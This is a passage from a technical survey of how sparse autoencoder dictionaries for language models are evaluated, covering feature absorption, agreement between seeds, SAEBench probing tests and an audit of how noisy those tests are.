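Wang and colleagues then compared the dictionaries in pairs. A pair agrees if the dictionary with the higher interpretability score also steers better. Without ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

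τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The τ between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the scores put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the association may come from sparsity affecting both scores. Among dictionaries with similar L0, the average τ was 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero.

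Most latents steer poorly, so the researchers also looked for the best ones in each dictionary. They amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. Steering with latents chosen this way more than doubled the average steering score for all three models, but the correlation (τ) fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They kept the best-performing group of latents for each dictionary, so luck in that choice may have weakened the correlation somewhat.

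The link is probably weak in part because detection measures how well a description predicts when a latent is active, while steering depends on what the latent does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent with a detection score of 0.6 that makes a model produce words about reputation, though no simple description of the input predicts when it is active. In their tests, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have effects on the output that were slightly easier to describe.

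All 90 dictionaries came from models trained without a regularizer, so the study doesn't show whether a regularizer that raises interpretability scores also improves steering. To claim that it does, an evaluator would need to steer models trained with and without the regularizer, choosing the latents by the same rule in both.

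## Feature splitting, absorption and agreement between dictionaries

A dictionary can divide a model's features in a misleading way even if every latent gets a good interpretability score. A latent may seem to represent a general property but miss many of its cases, or retraining the dictionary may divide the features differently. Researchers have tests for both problems, but a regularizer can improve either test's results without making the model easier to understand.

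### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for mathematics, while a larger dictionary has separate latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

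One way to detect splits is to train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise the starting letter from the best single latent, then from the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, it counts as part of a split. In a typical case, the second latent added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01.

Splits like this do little harm, because a person can easily find both latents, and either level of detail may be useful. Some splits are improvements. *MetaSAEs* reports as a success that its penalty replaced one latent for the word "too" with two, one for the sense "excessively" and one for "also". The number of splits is therefore a poor score for a regularizer, because a higher number isn't reliably better or worse.

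### Absorption

Absorption is more harmful because it leaves exceptions that are hard to see. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead.

The "short" latent's decoder column contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's column. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the activations. Setting it to zero made the model much less confident that "short" starts with S, so the model was getting the word's first letter from this latent. Setting it to zero had no significant effect when the researchers had already removed the "starts with S" component from it.

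Someone reading the main latent's strongest examples would see only words that start with S and would have no reason to suspect the gap.

### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Consider a general feature, such as "starts with S", and a specific feature that occurs in 20% of its cases and never without it. A dictionary could keep the two separate, or it could use one merged latent for the specific cases:

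| | Separate latents | Merged latent for the specific cases |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents, general feature alone (80%) | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents, both features (20%) | 2 | 1 |
| Average L0 on these cases | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Reconstruction | Perfect | Perfect |
| Cases the general latent catches | 100% | 80% |

The merged solution is sparser and reconstructs equally well, so it scores better on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. However, its general latent now misses one case in five, which makes it worse for anyone who relies on that latent.

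Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reach this solution gradually. Let g and s be the general and specific directions, both of length 1 and at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

general latent: encoder g − δs, decoder g

specific latent: encoder s, decoder s + δg

When both features are present, the input is g + s. The general latent has the value 1 − δ and the specific latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

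(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

This is perfect for every δ. The average sum of the latents' values, which an L1 penalty acts on, is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (2 − δ) = 1.2 − 0.2δ

Every increase in δ lowers the penalty, so training pushes δ towards 1. L0 stays at 1.2 until δ reaches 1, when the general latent stops activating.

The proof lets the specific latent's decoder column grow longer as δ rises. If the column has a fixed length, as it usually does, the latent's value must rise to √2, and full absorption lowers the average sum to 1.08 rather than 1.0, which is still below the 1.2 without absorption. TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries have no L1 penalty, but they limit how many latents can be active, and absorption makes room for another one, which improves reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK dictionary trained on artificial data.

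They also trained a standard dictionary on four artificial features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, in 20% of the other's cases, the dictionary absorbed the general feature, as in the worked example.

These artificial features had no superposition, so a regularizer that removed superposition completely could still leave the reward for absorption in place. That reward depends on which features occur together, which depends largely on the text. If absorption falls in a regularized model, reduced superposition is not an obvious explanation, and the evaluator should look for others.

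### The first-letter test

Measuring absorption requires a general property whose true cases are known. Chanin and colleagues chose a word's first letter because anyone can check it. Their test has five steps:

1. Take tokens made only of English letters and put each one in a prompt that asks for its first letter, after a few solved examples. Record the model's activations at that token. For each letter, train a probe on 80% of the tokens and keep the rest for testing.
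2. Find the main latents for each letter. Start with the best single latent and add others as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that an ordinary split doesn't count as absorption.
3. Collect the misses, which are test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
4. For each miss, estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter over the others. Count the miss as absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
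5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly recognises 1,000 tokens that start with S, and the main latent fails to activate on 150 of them. If another latent clearly accounts for 60 of those misses, the absorption rate is 6%. The rate excludes the other 90 misses, although the main latent fails on those tokens too.

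The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other people had trained. They think their measured rate is too low, because it excludes cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the main latent fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original token has little effect.

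### How SAEBench changed the test

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the test for SAEBench so that it works at every layer. Instead of setting latents to zero, they measure how much each one contributes along the probe's direction. If M is the main latents' total contribution and A is the total from the absorbing latents, the score for a token is

absorption = A / (A + M)

If the main latent supplies 3 units and other latents supply 1, the token's score is 0.25. The original test would score this token as zero because the main latent is still active. Tokens with no absorption score zero, and the metric averages the scores over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench reports 1 minus this average, so a higher published number means less absorption.

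This version catches partial and shared absorption, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the absorbing latents. In the benchmark's published settings, any other active latent can count if its contribution is positive, however small. Some columns will point slightly towards the letter's direction by chance, and this is probably more common when directions are crowded. A regularizer that spread the directions out could therefore improve the score without filling any gaps in the main latents. A sample of cases is worth checking with the original test, at least in the early layers.

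### What else changes the absorption rate

Sparser dictionaries have more absorption. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce absorption by replacing random words in the dictionary's training text with "...", which breaks up words that usually occur together. On Pythia-160M, their method raised the score (higher is better) by 0.6 to 2.4 points at a fixed L0. Increasing L0 from 20 to 160 without the method raised it by 11.3 points, from 86.1 to 97.4. On Gemma-2-2B, the method helped at an L0 of 20 and 40 but did slightly worse than the baseline at 80 and 160. A small difference in L0 between a regularized model and its control could therefore easily change the score more than regularizing the model does.

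Chanin and colleagues found that the main latents in dictionaries with a high L0 miss fewer tokens that start with their letter but fire on more tokens that start with other letters, so a high L0 doesn't solve the problem either. Reporting precision and recall alongside absorption shows whether one kind of error has replaced another.

Wider dictionaries also tend to show more absorption, probably because they have room for latents as specific as one for "short". This is another reason to give both models dictionaries of the same width.

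The hardest influence to control is how well the model represents spelling. The test leaves out tokens that the probe gets wrong, which is fair to the dictionary but can lower the absorption rate when a model represents spelling less well. Suppose the control's probe is right on 800 common words and 200 rare ones, and the dictionary absorbs 40 of the common words and 60 of the rare ones. The absorption rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. The regularized model has lost the spelling of the rare words, so its probe is right on only the 800 common ones. With the same 40 absorptions, its rate is 40/800, or 5%. The rate has halved even though the dictionary handles the common words exactly as before.

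Losing specific features has a similar effect. If the model no longer represents "short" separately, no "short" latent can fire in place of the general one. In the worked example, removing the specific feature gives an L0 of 1.0 and a general latent that fires whenever the general feature is present. The model has only become simpler, but the result looks as if absorption has been completely fixed.

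Model size may matter for the same reason. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption patterns differ substantially between Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. They suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as spelling more weakly.

Evaluators should report the probe's accuracy for each model and calculate absorption on the tokens that both models' probes classify correctly. In the example with rare words, this gives 5% for both models. This comparison doesn't detect the loss of specific features, so evaluators also need to check whether each model still distinguishes individual words.

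Testing for a token's first letter is pointless in models whose tokens are single characters, such as Lai and Heimersheim's Shakespeare models. An evaluator could instead test whether a latent for vowels fails to activate on "e", or whether one for punctuation fails to activate on commas. SAEBench's version of the absorption test suits this better because it doesn't require the model to answer a question.

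### The Matryoshka trade-off

Absorption is less beneficial in a Matryoshka dictionary because, as *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, each nested dictionary has to reconstruct the input alone. In the worked example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general latent but not the specific one. When both features are present and the general latent fires, the smallest dictionary fails to reconstruct only s, so its squared error is 1. If the general latent doesn't fire, the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither g nor s, and the error is 2. Absorption still saves an active latent in the full dictionary, but it now adds reconstruction error in the smallest one.

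In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of L0, including absorption and several tests of whether a dictionary keeps separate concepts apart. However, their reconstruction was slightly worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every other kind of dictionary but only slightly worse for Matryoshka. Matryoshka's advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and on Pythia-160M, Matryoshka dictionaries no longer did best in a test of removing unwanted correlations.

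Since changing the dictionary can reduce absorption so much, a regularizer needs to beat that simpler option. If a Matryoshka dictionary trained on the control model shows as little absorption as a TopK dictionary trained on the regularized model, there is no need to retrain the model just to reduce absorption.

### Measuring agreement between seeds

If a model had one natural set of features and dictionaries reliably found it, two dictionaries trained from different seeds should contain the same latents. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so the evaluator first has to match them. The usual method compares directions by cosine similarity, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

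Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of the same latent in the other dictionary with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only about 30% of latents were shared between two dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for dictionaries of about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others.

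Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The closest latent in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. A single dictionary probably misses many patterns that a person would find meaningful.

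Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between dictionaries fell with more latents or a higher L0, rose with longer training, and was higher for ReLU dictionaries than for TopK ones. Since a higher L0 usually reduces absorption but here reduced agreement, they doubt that absorption is the main reason dictionaries disagree. An evaluator who changes L0 may therefore improve absorption at the expense of agreement, or the reverse.

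### The case for prioritizing consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat agreement as an essential test of a dictionary. If the latents change with every run, other researchers can't easily reproduce a finding about one of them, and people have to repeat the work of describing them. They propose reporting the average similarity after the best one-to-one matching:

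agreement = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of latents, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the matched decoder columns. TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, because Song and colleagues used smaller dictionaries at a different place in the model and chose the settings that gave the highest agreement. Their score is also an average, whereas the 42% is a share above a threshold. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45, the average would be 0.80.

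Their results support the idea that agreement between dictionaries reflects meaning. A language model rated the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

Paulo and Belrose conclude instead from the disagreement that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes a similar view, but still recommends reporting stability across seeds. Song and colleagues reply that even a merely useful division is worth more if it is stable. That seems right, though a stable division can still be a bad one.

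### Would higher agreement show that a model is easier to decompose?

Higher agreement between dictionaries would be weak evidence that a model has become easier to decompose, because agreement can change for many other reasons, including how the dictionaries are trained. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that a small penalty on a dictionary's weights increased the share of latents common to three seeds and roughly doubled the success rate of steering. The language model was unchanged, and the average interpretability score stayed roughly the same. The dictionaries for both models being compared therefore need the same training recipe.

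Even then, a regularizer could raise agreement by removing rare features. In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. Losing the rare latents would raise the average even if none of the others became more reproducible.

Agreement also depends on the number of dimensions. In 64 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of about 0.4 with the closest of 1,000 other random directions. With 768 dimensions and 16,384 directions, the figure is about 0.15. A regularizer that squeezes activations into fewer dimensions could raise agreement for this reason alone, so the evaluator should also report the score for random directions with the same spread as each model's activations.

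Low agreement can be fairly harmless. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The dictionaries matched the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but their agreement with one another was only 0.77, because the extra latents gave them several good ways to represent the same feature. A regularizer that reduced the number of features might also create surplus latents and so lower agreement.

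Dictionaries may also disagree mainly on latents that have little effect on the model's loss. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. On average, a latent from one dictionary reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. Removing unstable latents raised the loss much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. The unstable latents also occupied roughly the same region of activation space in each dictionary, which suggests that the dictionaries were often dividing up the same region along different axes. Measuring agreement separately for the latents that most affect the loss would show whether a regularizer has changed anything important.

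A similarity threshold of 0.7 can hide absorption. Suppose one dictionary keeps g and s separate and another has fully absorbed g into the specific latent. The specific latents' decoder columns then point along s and s + g, and the general latents' encoders point along g and g − s. Each pair has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707. The remaining directions match exactly, so both pairs of latents count as shared, although one dictionary's general latent misses 20% of its cases. With a stricter threshold, such as 0.9, neither pair would count as shared.

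No threshold helps when all the dictionaries make the same mistake. Because absorption lowers the training loss, every seed may learn the same merged latent. The dictionaries would then agree perfectly, even though the general latent has the same gap in each of them. The model itself can also merge features, as in the earlier example of "French" and "legal text". Dictionaries from every seed will probably find the regularized model's single direction, while those trained on the control may disagree because its two features are separate but harder to recover. If they do, the regularized model gets the higher agreement score because it no longer distinguishes French from legal text. Detecting this requires a test on texts with known labels.

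## Testing latents against labelled concepts

Many datasets label concepts that a language model probably represents, such as the profession of the person in a biography. An evaluator can use these labels to check whether a dictionary gives a concept its own latents or mixes it with other concepts. SAEBench includes four tests of this kind. They cover only labelled concepts, and a 2026 audit found two of the four tests too unreliable to use.

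### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how well a handful of latents can identify a concept. It needs texts with a yes-or-no label for that concept. Karvonen and colleagues carry it out in four steps:

1. Run each text through the model and the dictionary, and average each latent's value over the text's tokens.
2. Find the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it.
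3. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on those k latents alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on new texts.

The 35 tasks cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. They test whether a concept sits in one or a few latents, so the probe reads only those, although a probe that reads the whole activation vector usually does better. In Gemma-2-2B, every dictionary did much better than single coordinates of the activation vector, which scored 0.65, but the dictionaries' scores were close together.

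The choice of texts without the concept matters as much here as in detection tests. In the earlier example, a regularized model merged "French" and "legal text". A latent that follows the merged direction identifies French perfectly if all the other texts are English news stories. But if the test set has equal numbers of French legal texts, other French texts, English legal texts and other English texts, the latent classifies only about 75% of them correctly, because it responds the same way to an English contract and a French news story. A latent can also score well by responding to a telltale word, such as "court" in lawyers' biographies, so reading the text on which the chosen latents fire is worthwhile.

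### Spurious correlation removal

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether switching off a few latents can remove an unwanted concept from a classifier. It needs two labels for each text, such as profession and gender.

The evaluator first trains a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier can rely on gender as much as on profession, so it makes many mistakes on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The evaluator then trains a second probe to detect gender, finds the n latents that contribute most to it, and sets them to zero. If those latents carry information about gender and little else, the first classifier should now do better on the balanced set:

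SCR = (A − B) / (C − B)

B is the biased classifier's accuracy before the change and A is its accuracy afterwards. C is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession, without the bias. If B is 0.65, A is 0.74 and C is 0.95, the score is (0.74 − 0.65)/(0.95 − 0.65), or 0.30. The procedure adds the dictionary's reconstruction error back to the activations, so only the chosen latents affect the result.

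### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether different concepts depend on different latents. Each text needs just one label from several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker.

The evaluator trains one probe per class and finds the n latents that contribute most to each probe. Setting the "dentist" latents to zero should lower the dentist probe's accuracy without affecting the other probes. The score is the average fall in accuracy for the matching probe minus the average fall for the other probes. If the dentist probe falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and the other four fall by 0.02 on average, the score for dentists is 0.20 − 0.02, or 0.18. A low score can mean that the latents carry too little of the concept or too much of the others, so it helps to report the two averages separately.

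Both SCR and TPP depend heavily on n, which ranges from 2 to 500 latents in the benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues mainly report results for n = 20, while the standard setting in the 2026 audit is n = 10.

### RAVEL

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests the language model's own answers instead of a separate classifier's. It needs a list of entities, each with several known attributes. Karvonen and colleagues use cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender).

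Suppose an evaluator wants to change the country a model associates with Paris from France to Japan without changing the language it associates with the city. The evaluator encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the dictionary, copies some of Tokyo's latent values to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. The cause score measures how often the targeted answer changes as intended. The isolation score measures how often the other answers stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two.

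In RAVEL, a training procedure uses 7,000 labelled examples to choose which latents to copy. RAVEL therefore measures how well a tool can separate attributes with a lot of help from labels, which may be much better than a person could do by reading the latents. Training a change of coordinates as well as the choice of what to copy gave a disentanglement score of 0.87, which is a rough ceiling.

### Scores from two different models

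Karvonen and colleagues designed these tests to compare dictionaries on the same model, and they warn that SCR and TPP can be misleading when the models differ. In one comparison, TPP was higher for dictionaries trained on a randomly initialized Pythia-1B than for dictionaries trained on the finished model. The probes on the random model were much less accurate to begin with, so changes in accuracy are hard to compare between the two models.

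SCR has a similar weakness. Suppose the biased classifier scores 0.65 on both the control and the regularized model, but the regularized model represents professions less well, so its C is 0.80 compared with 0.95 for the control. Switching off the gender latents raises accuracy to 0.71 in the control and 0.70 in the regularized model. SCR is then 0.06/0.30 = 0.20 for the control and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 for the regularized model, even though accuracy rose less in the regularized model.

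An evaluator should report the raw accuracies and use only concepts that a probe on the full activations detects about equally well in both models. RAVEL normally keeps the entities and prompts that the model answers best, so each model could get a different test. Keeping only those that both models answer correctly is fairer.

### How much scores vary on the same dictionary

Chanin audited all four tests, along with automated interpretability and a newer version of sparse probing. The newer version uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers by cross-validation, which means trying several settings and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples.

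The first part of the audit ran every test five times on the same public dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, with a different random seed each time. Because the dictionary was fixed, any variation in the results came from the test itself, such as the texts it sampled or the way its probes trained.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
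| Probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
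| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

TPP with 10 latents is so noisy that a difference between two dictionaries is meaningful only if it is larger than this dictionary's entire score. RAVEL's disentanglement score is much steadier than the cause and isolation scores it averages, probably because reseeding tends to raise one and lower the other.

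### The smallest reliable difference

Suppose two dictionaries are equally good and an evaluator scores each once. Each score contains random noise with standard deviation σ, so the difference between the two scores has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. If we knew σ, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, to be significant at the 5% level.

We only have s, an estimate of σ from five runs. To allow for that, Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

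smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sparse probing with one latent, this is 3.93 × 0.009, or about 0.035. Repeating the test lowers the threshold. With S runs of each dictionary, it becomes t × s√(2/S), where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. That gives about 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. (The audit gives roughly 1.6s and 1.0s, which are lower than its own formula produces.)

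These thresholds are approximate. With five runs, the true σ could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times s, and the noise also differs between dictionaries. For a similar dictionary with about 16,000 latents, the standard deviation for single-latent probing was 0.004, which gives a threshold of 0.016.

The formula also covers only scoring noise. A difference above the threshold suggests that two particular dictionaries differ on the test, but a new training run might reverse that difference. In the audit's comparison of four Matryoshka variants, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation in single-latent sparse probing and the variant for 5%. An evaluator comparing a regularizer with a control still needs several trained models of each kind.

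### Scores during training

The second part of the audit tested whether each measure improved as a dictionary learned, as a good measure usually should. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka dictionaries on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Scores rose steadily on both versions of sparse probing, on automated interpretability and on RAVEL disentanglement.

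With longer training, TPP rose for all four dictionaries when the test switched off 10 latents, but fell for all four at 50 or more. SCR with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A falling score doesn't prove that a test is wrong, because longer training might make a dictionary worse at separating some concepts. That explanation is less convincing here because whether the score rose or fell depended on how many latents the test switched off.

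Chanin used the same runs to measure how well each test distinguishes very different dictionaries, dividing the spread between the four dictionaries' average scores by the typical jitter between checkpoints. The ratio was about 14 for squared error, 5 to 7 for probing on 113 datasets, and 3 to 4 for ordinary sparse probing. It was 2.6 for RAVEL disentanglement, 1.8 for automated interpretability, and 1.0 or less for RAVEL's cause and isolation scores.

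Similar dictionaries were much harder to tell apart. Seven of the 34 metrics reliably separated the Matryoshka variants, and three of those seven measured something other than reconstruction: probing on 113 datasets with one latent, the same test with five, and RAVEL disentanglement. The metrics also ranked the variants inconsistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different dictionaries. Most of these tests are therefore unlikely to detect a regularizer's effect if it is small.

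### Checking the tests against known features

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, which have 16,384 known features. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a more specific feature can be active only when its parent is. Some features are also much more common than others.

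Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on these activations, covering five dictionary types and seven levels of L0. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for roughly the most common quarter of the features. Chanin measured the dictionaries' true quality by how closely the latents' directions matched the features' directions and how accurately the latents fired when the features were present. Chanin then built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, and checked whether better dictionaries got higher scores.

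Sparse probing with 16 latents agreed fairly well with the direction measure, with a rank correlation of 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of features. Combinations are a useful test because a human label may cover several features, such as the capital and lowercase forms of a letter. The main problem was that nearly every dictionary scored above 0.99 on single features, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test couldn't separate adequate dictionaries from good ones.

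TPP with 10 latents had almost no correlation with the direction measure (−0.03) and a correlation of −0.69 with the firing measure. Its correlation with the direction measure was higher (0.42) when the targets were rare features that the dictionaries had little room to learn, although those targets should have shown no relationship.

SCR with 10 latents looked better, with a correlation of 0.65 between score and dictionary quality, but a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a single unwanted feature, so switching off ten also removes information that the classifier needs. With 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. The correlation at 10 latents also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when the artificial data was changed, though each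 figure comes from only five dictionaries.

Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues had found clear differences in SCR between kinds of dictionary, including a large advantage for Matryoshka. The audit makes SCR weak evidence for that advantage, though it doesn't show that the advantage isn't real. An evaluator still using SCR should keep n at 20 or below, where its correlation with the direction measure was positive on the main artificial data.

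The audit found that probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test. The artificial version of this test supports the general method, but it can't show whether those datasets are a good choice. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, because the artificial activations have no text to describe and no language model to answer questions. We therefore can't tell whether the steady scores from these two tests track a dictionary's true quality.

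Probing also doesn't test the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a real dictionary, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction, both probing scores and the automated interpretability score barely changed, but RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290. It therefore makes sense to report probing on 113 datasets together with RAVEL disentanglement or a reconstruction measure, since these depend on the decoder.

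### Applying the threshold to an adapted model

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B around a fixed TopK dictionary with 18,432 latents to improve its spliced loss, adapting every layer of the model. They also reported SAEBench scores before and after fine-tuning. The thresholds below are 3.93 times the reseed standard deviations that Chanin measured on the two Gemma-2-2B dictionaries.

| Test | Original model | Adapted model | Change | Threshold, 65,000 latents | Threshold, 16,000 latents |
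|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.732 | 0.760 | +0.028 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.253 | 0.260 | +0.007 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 50 latents | 0.448 | 0.447 | −0.001 | 0.063 | 0.086 |
| SCR, 100 latents | 0.400 | 0.526 | +0.126 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 2 latents | 0.007 | 0.013 | +0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
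| TPP, 5 latents | 0.014 | 0.023 | +0.009 | 0.008 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.023 | 0.035 | +0.012 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| TPP, 100 latents | 0.194 | 0.266 | +0.072 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.372 | 0.412 | +0.040 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Absorption | 0.205 | 0.210 | +0.005 | not audited | not audited |

SCR scores should be compared with the same number of latents switched off. The paper's summary gives the highest score for each model, 0.526 after adaptation and 0.448 before, but the first comes from switching off 100 latents and the second from switching off 50. At 100 latents, the gain is larger than the 0.078 difference between these scores, and at 50 there is no gain.

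The only clear gains under the larger dictionary's thresholds are in SCR with 100 latents and TPP with 2, 5 and 500 latents. Single-latent probing rose from 0.732 to 0.760, a gain of 0.028, which is less than the 0.035 required. Under the smaller dictionary's thresholds, the probing gain is large enough to pass, but the gain in TPP with 5 latents is not. The smaller dictionary is closer in width to the one that Chen and colleagues used, but it is a JumpReLU dictionary, so neither set of thresholds is an exact match.

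Using the same seed for both models would also lower the thresholds, because both would be tested on the same sample of texts and some of the noise would cancel. If r is the correlation between the noise in the two scores, the threshold is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the threshold from 0.035 to 0.025, and the probing gain would pass it. SAEBench aims for reproducible scores, so the two runs may well have shared a seed. Running the test several times on both models would be the best way to settle the question.

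The gains in SCR and TPP are harder to interpret, even where they clearly exceed the noise. On the artificial data, SCR with 100 latents had a slightly negative correlation with the direction measure, and TPP with 500 latents fell as real dictionaries trained. All seven TPP scores in the full results rose after adaptation, which is some evidence of improvement, but the scores aren't independent because they come from overlapping sets of latents. Automated interpretability and absorption barely changed. The results suggest that adaptation changed how the classifiers respond to the dictionary's latents, but they are weak evidence that the model's concepts became better separated.

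### When the training objective contains the test labels

Some training methods give the model concept labels. If an evaluator then scores the model on the same labels, a higher score may show only that the model learned what its training rewarded. This is a more direct version of the problem of rewarding low dictionary loss and then testing for it.

*Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, 2026) describes a model trained on data labelled with a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts. A concept module just before the model's output splits each activation vector into three parts: known concepts from the library, further concepts that the model discovers, and a remainder. Training rewards the model for predicting text, detecting the known concepts, reconstructing the activation vector, and keeping known and discovered concepts separate.

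Guide Labs reports that four measures improve as training compute increases:

- how accurately the module detects the known concepts
- how separate the known and discovered parts are
- how much of each prediction passes through concepts instead of the remainder
- how well the words that each concept promotes match its human label

Guide Labs' accompanying technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes these trends across three orders of magnitude of compute and two types of language model. Fits to smaller models closely predicted three of the four results for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the fourth was better than predicted.

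The first two measures correspond directly to parts of the training objective. Knowing that this training still works in larger models is useful, but larger models usually learn to classify text better anyway. The training targets the match between a concept's words and its label less directly, so improvement there is somewhat more informative. Guide Labs fairly describes the measures as tests of "the specific interface that the architecture was trained to provide". They don't show whether the discovered concepts, or anything in the remainder, have become easier to understand. They also can't show whether an ordinary model would be harder to decompose, because it has no concept module.

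A fairer test would leave some concepts out of training. The developer could remove 3,000 concepts from the library, along with any near-duplicates, and train the model on the rest. An evaluator would then train new dictionaries on this model and on a control, and run sparse probing on both groups of concepts. If single-latent accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.95 on the concepts used in training, but only from 0.75 to 0.76 on the ones left out, the method has taught the model a set of labels but done little for the rest of its features.

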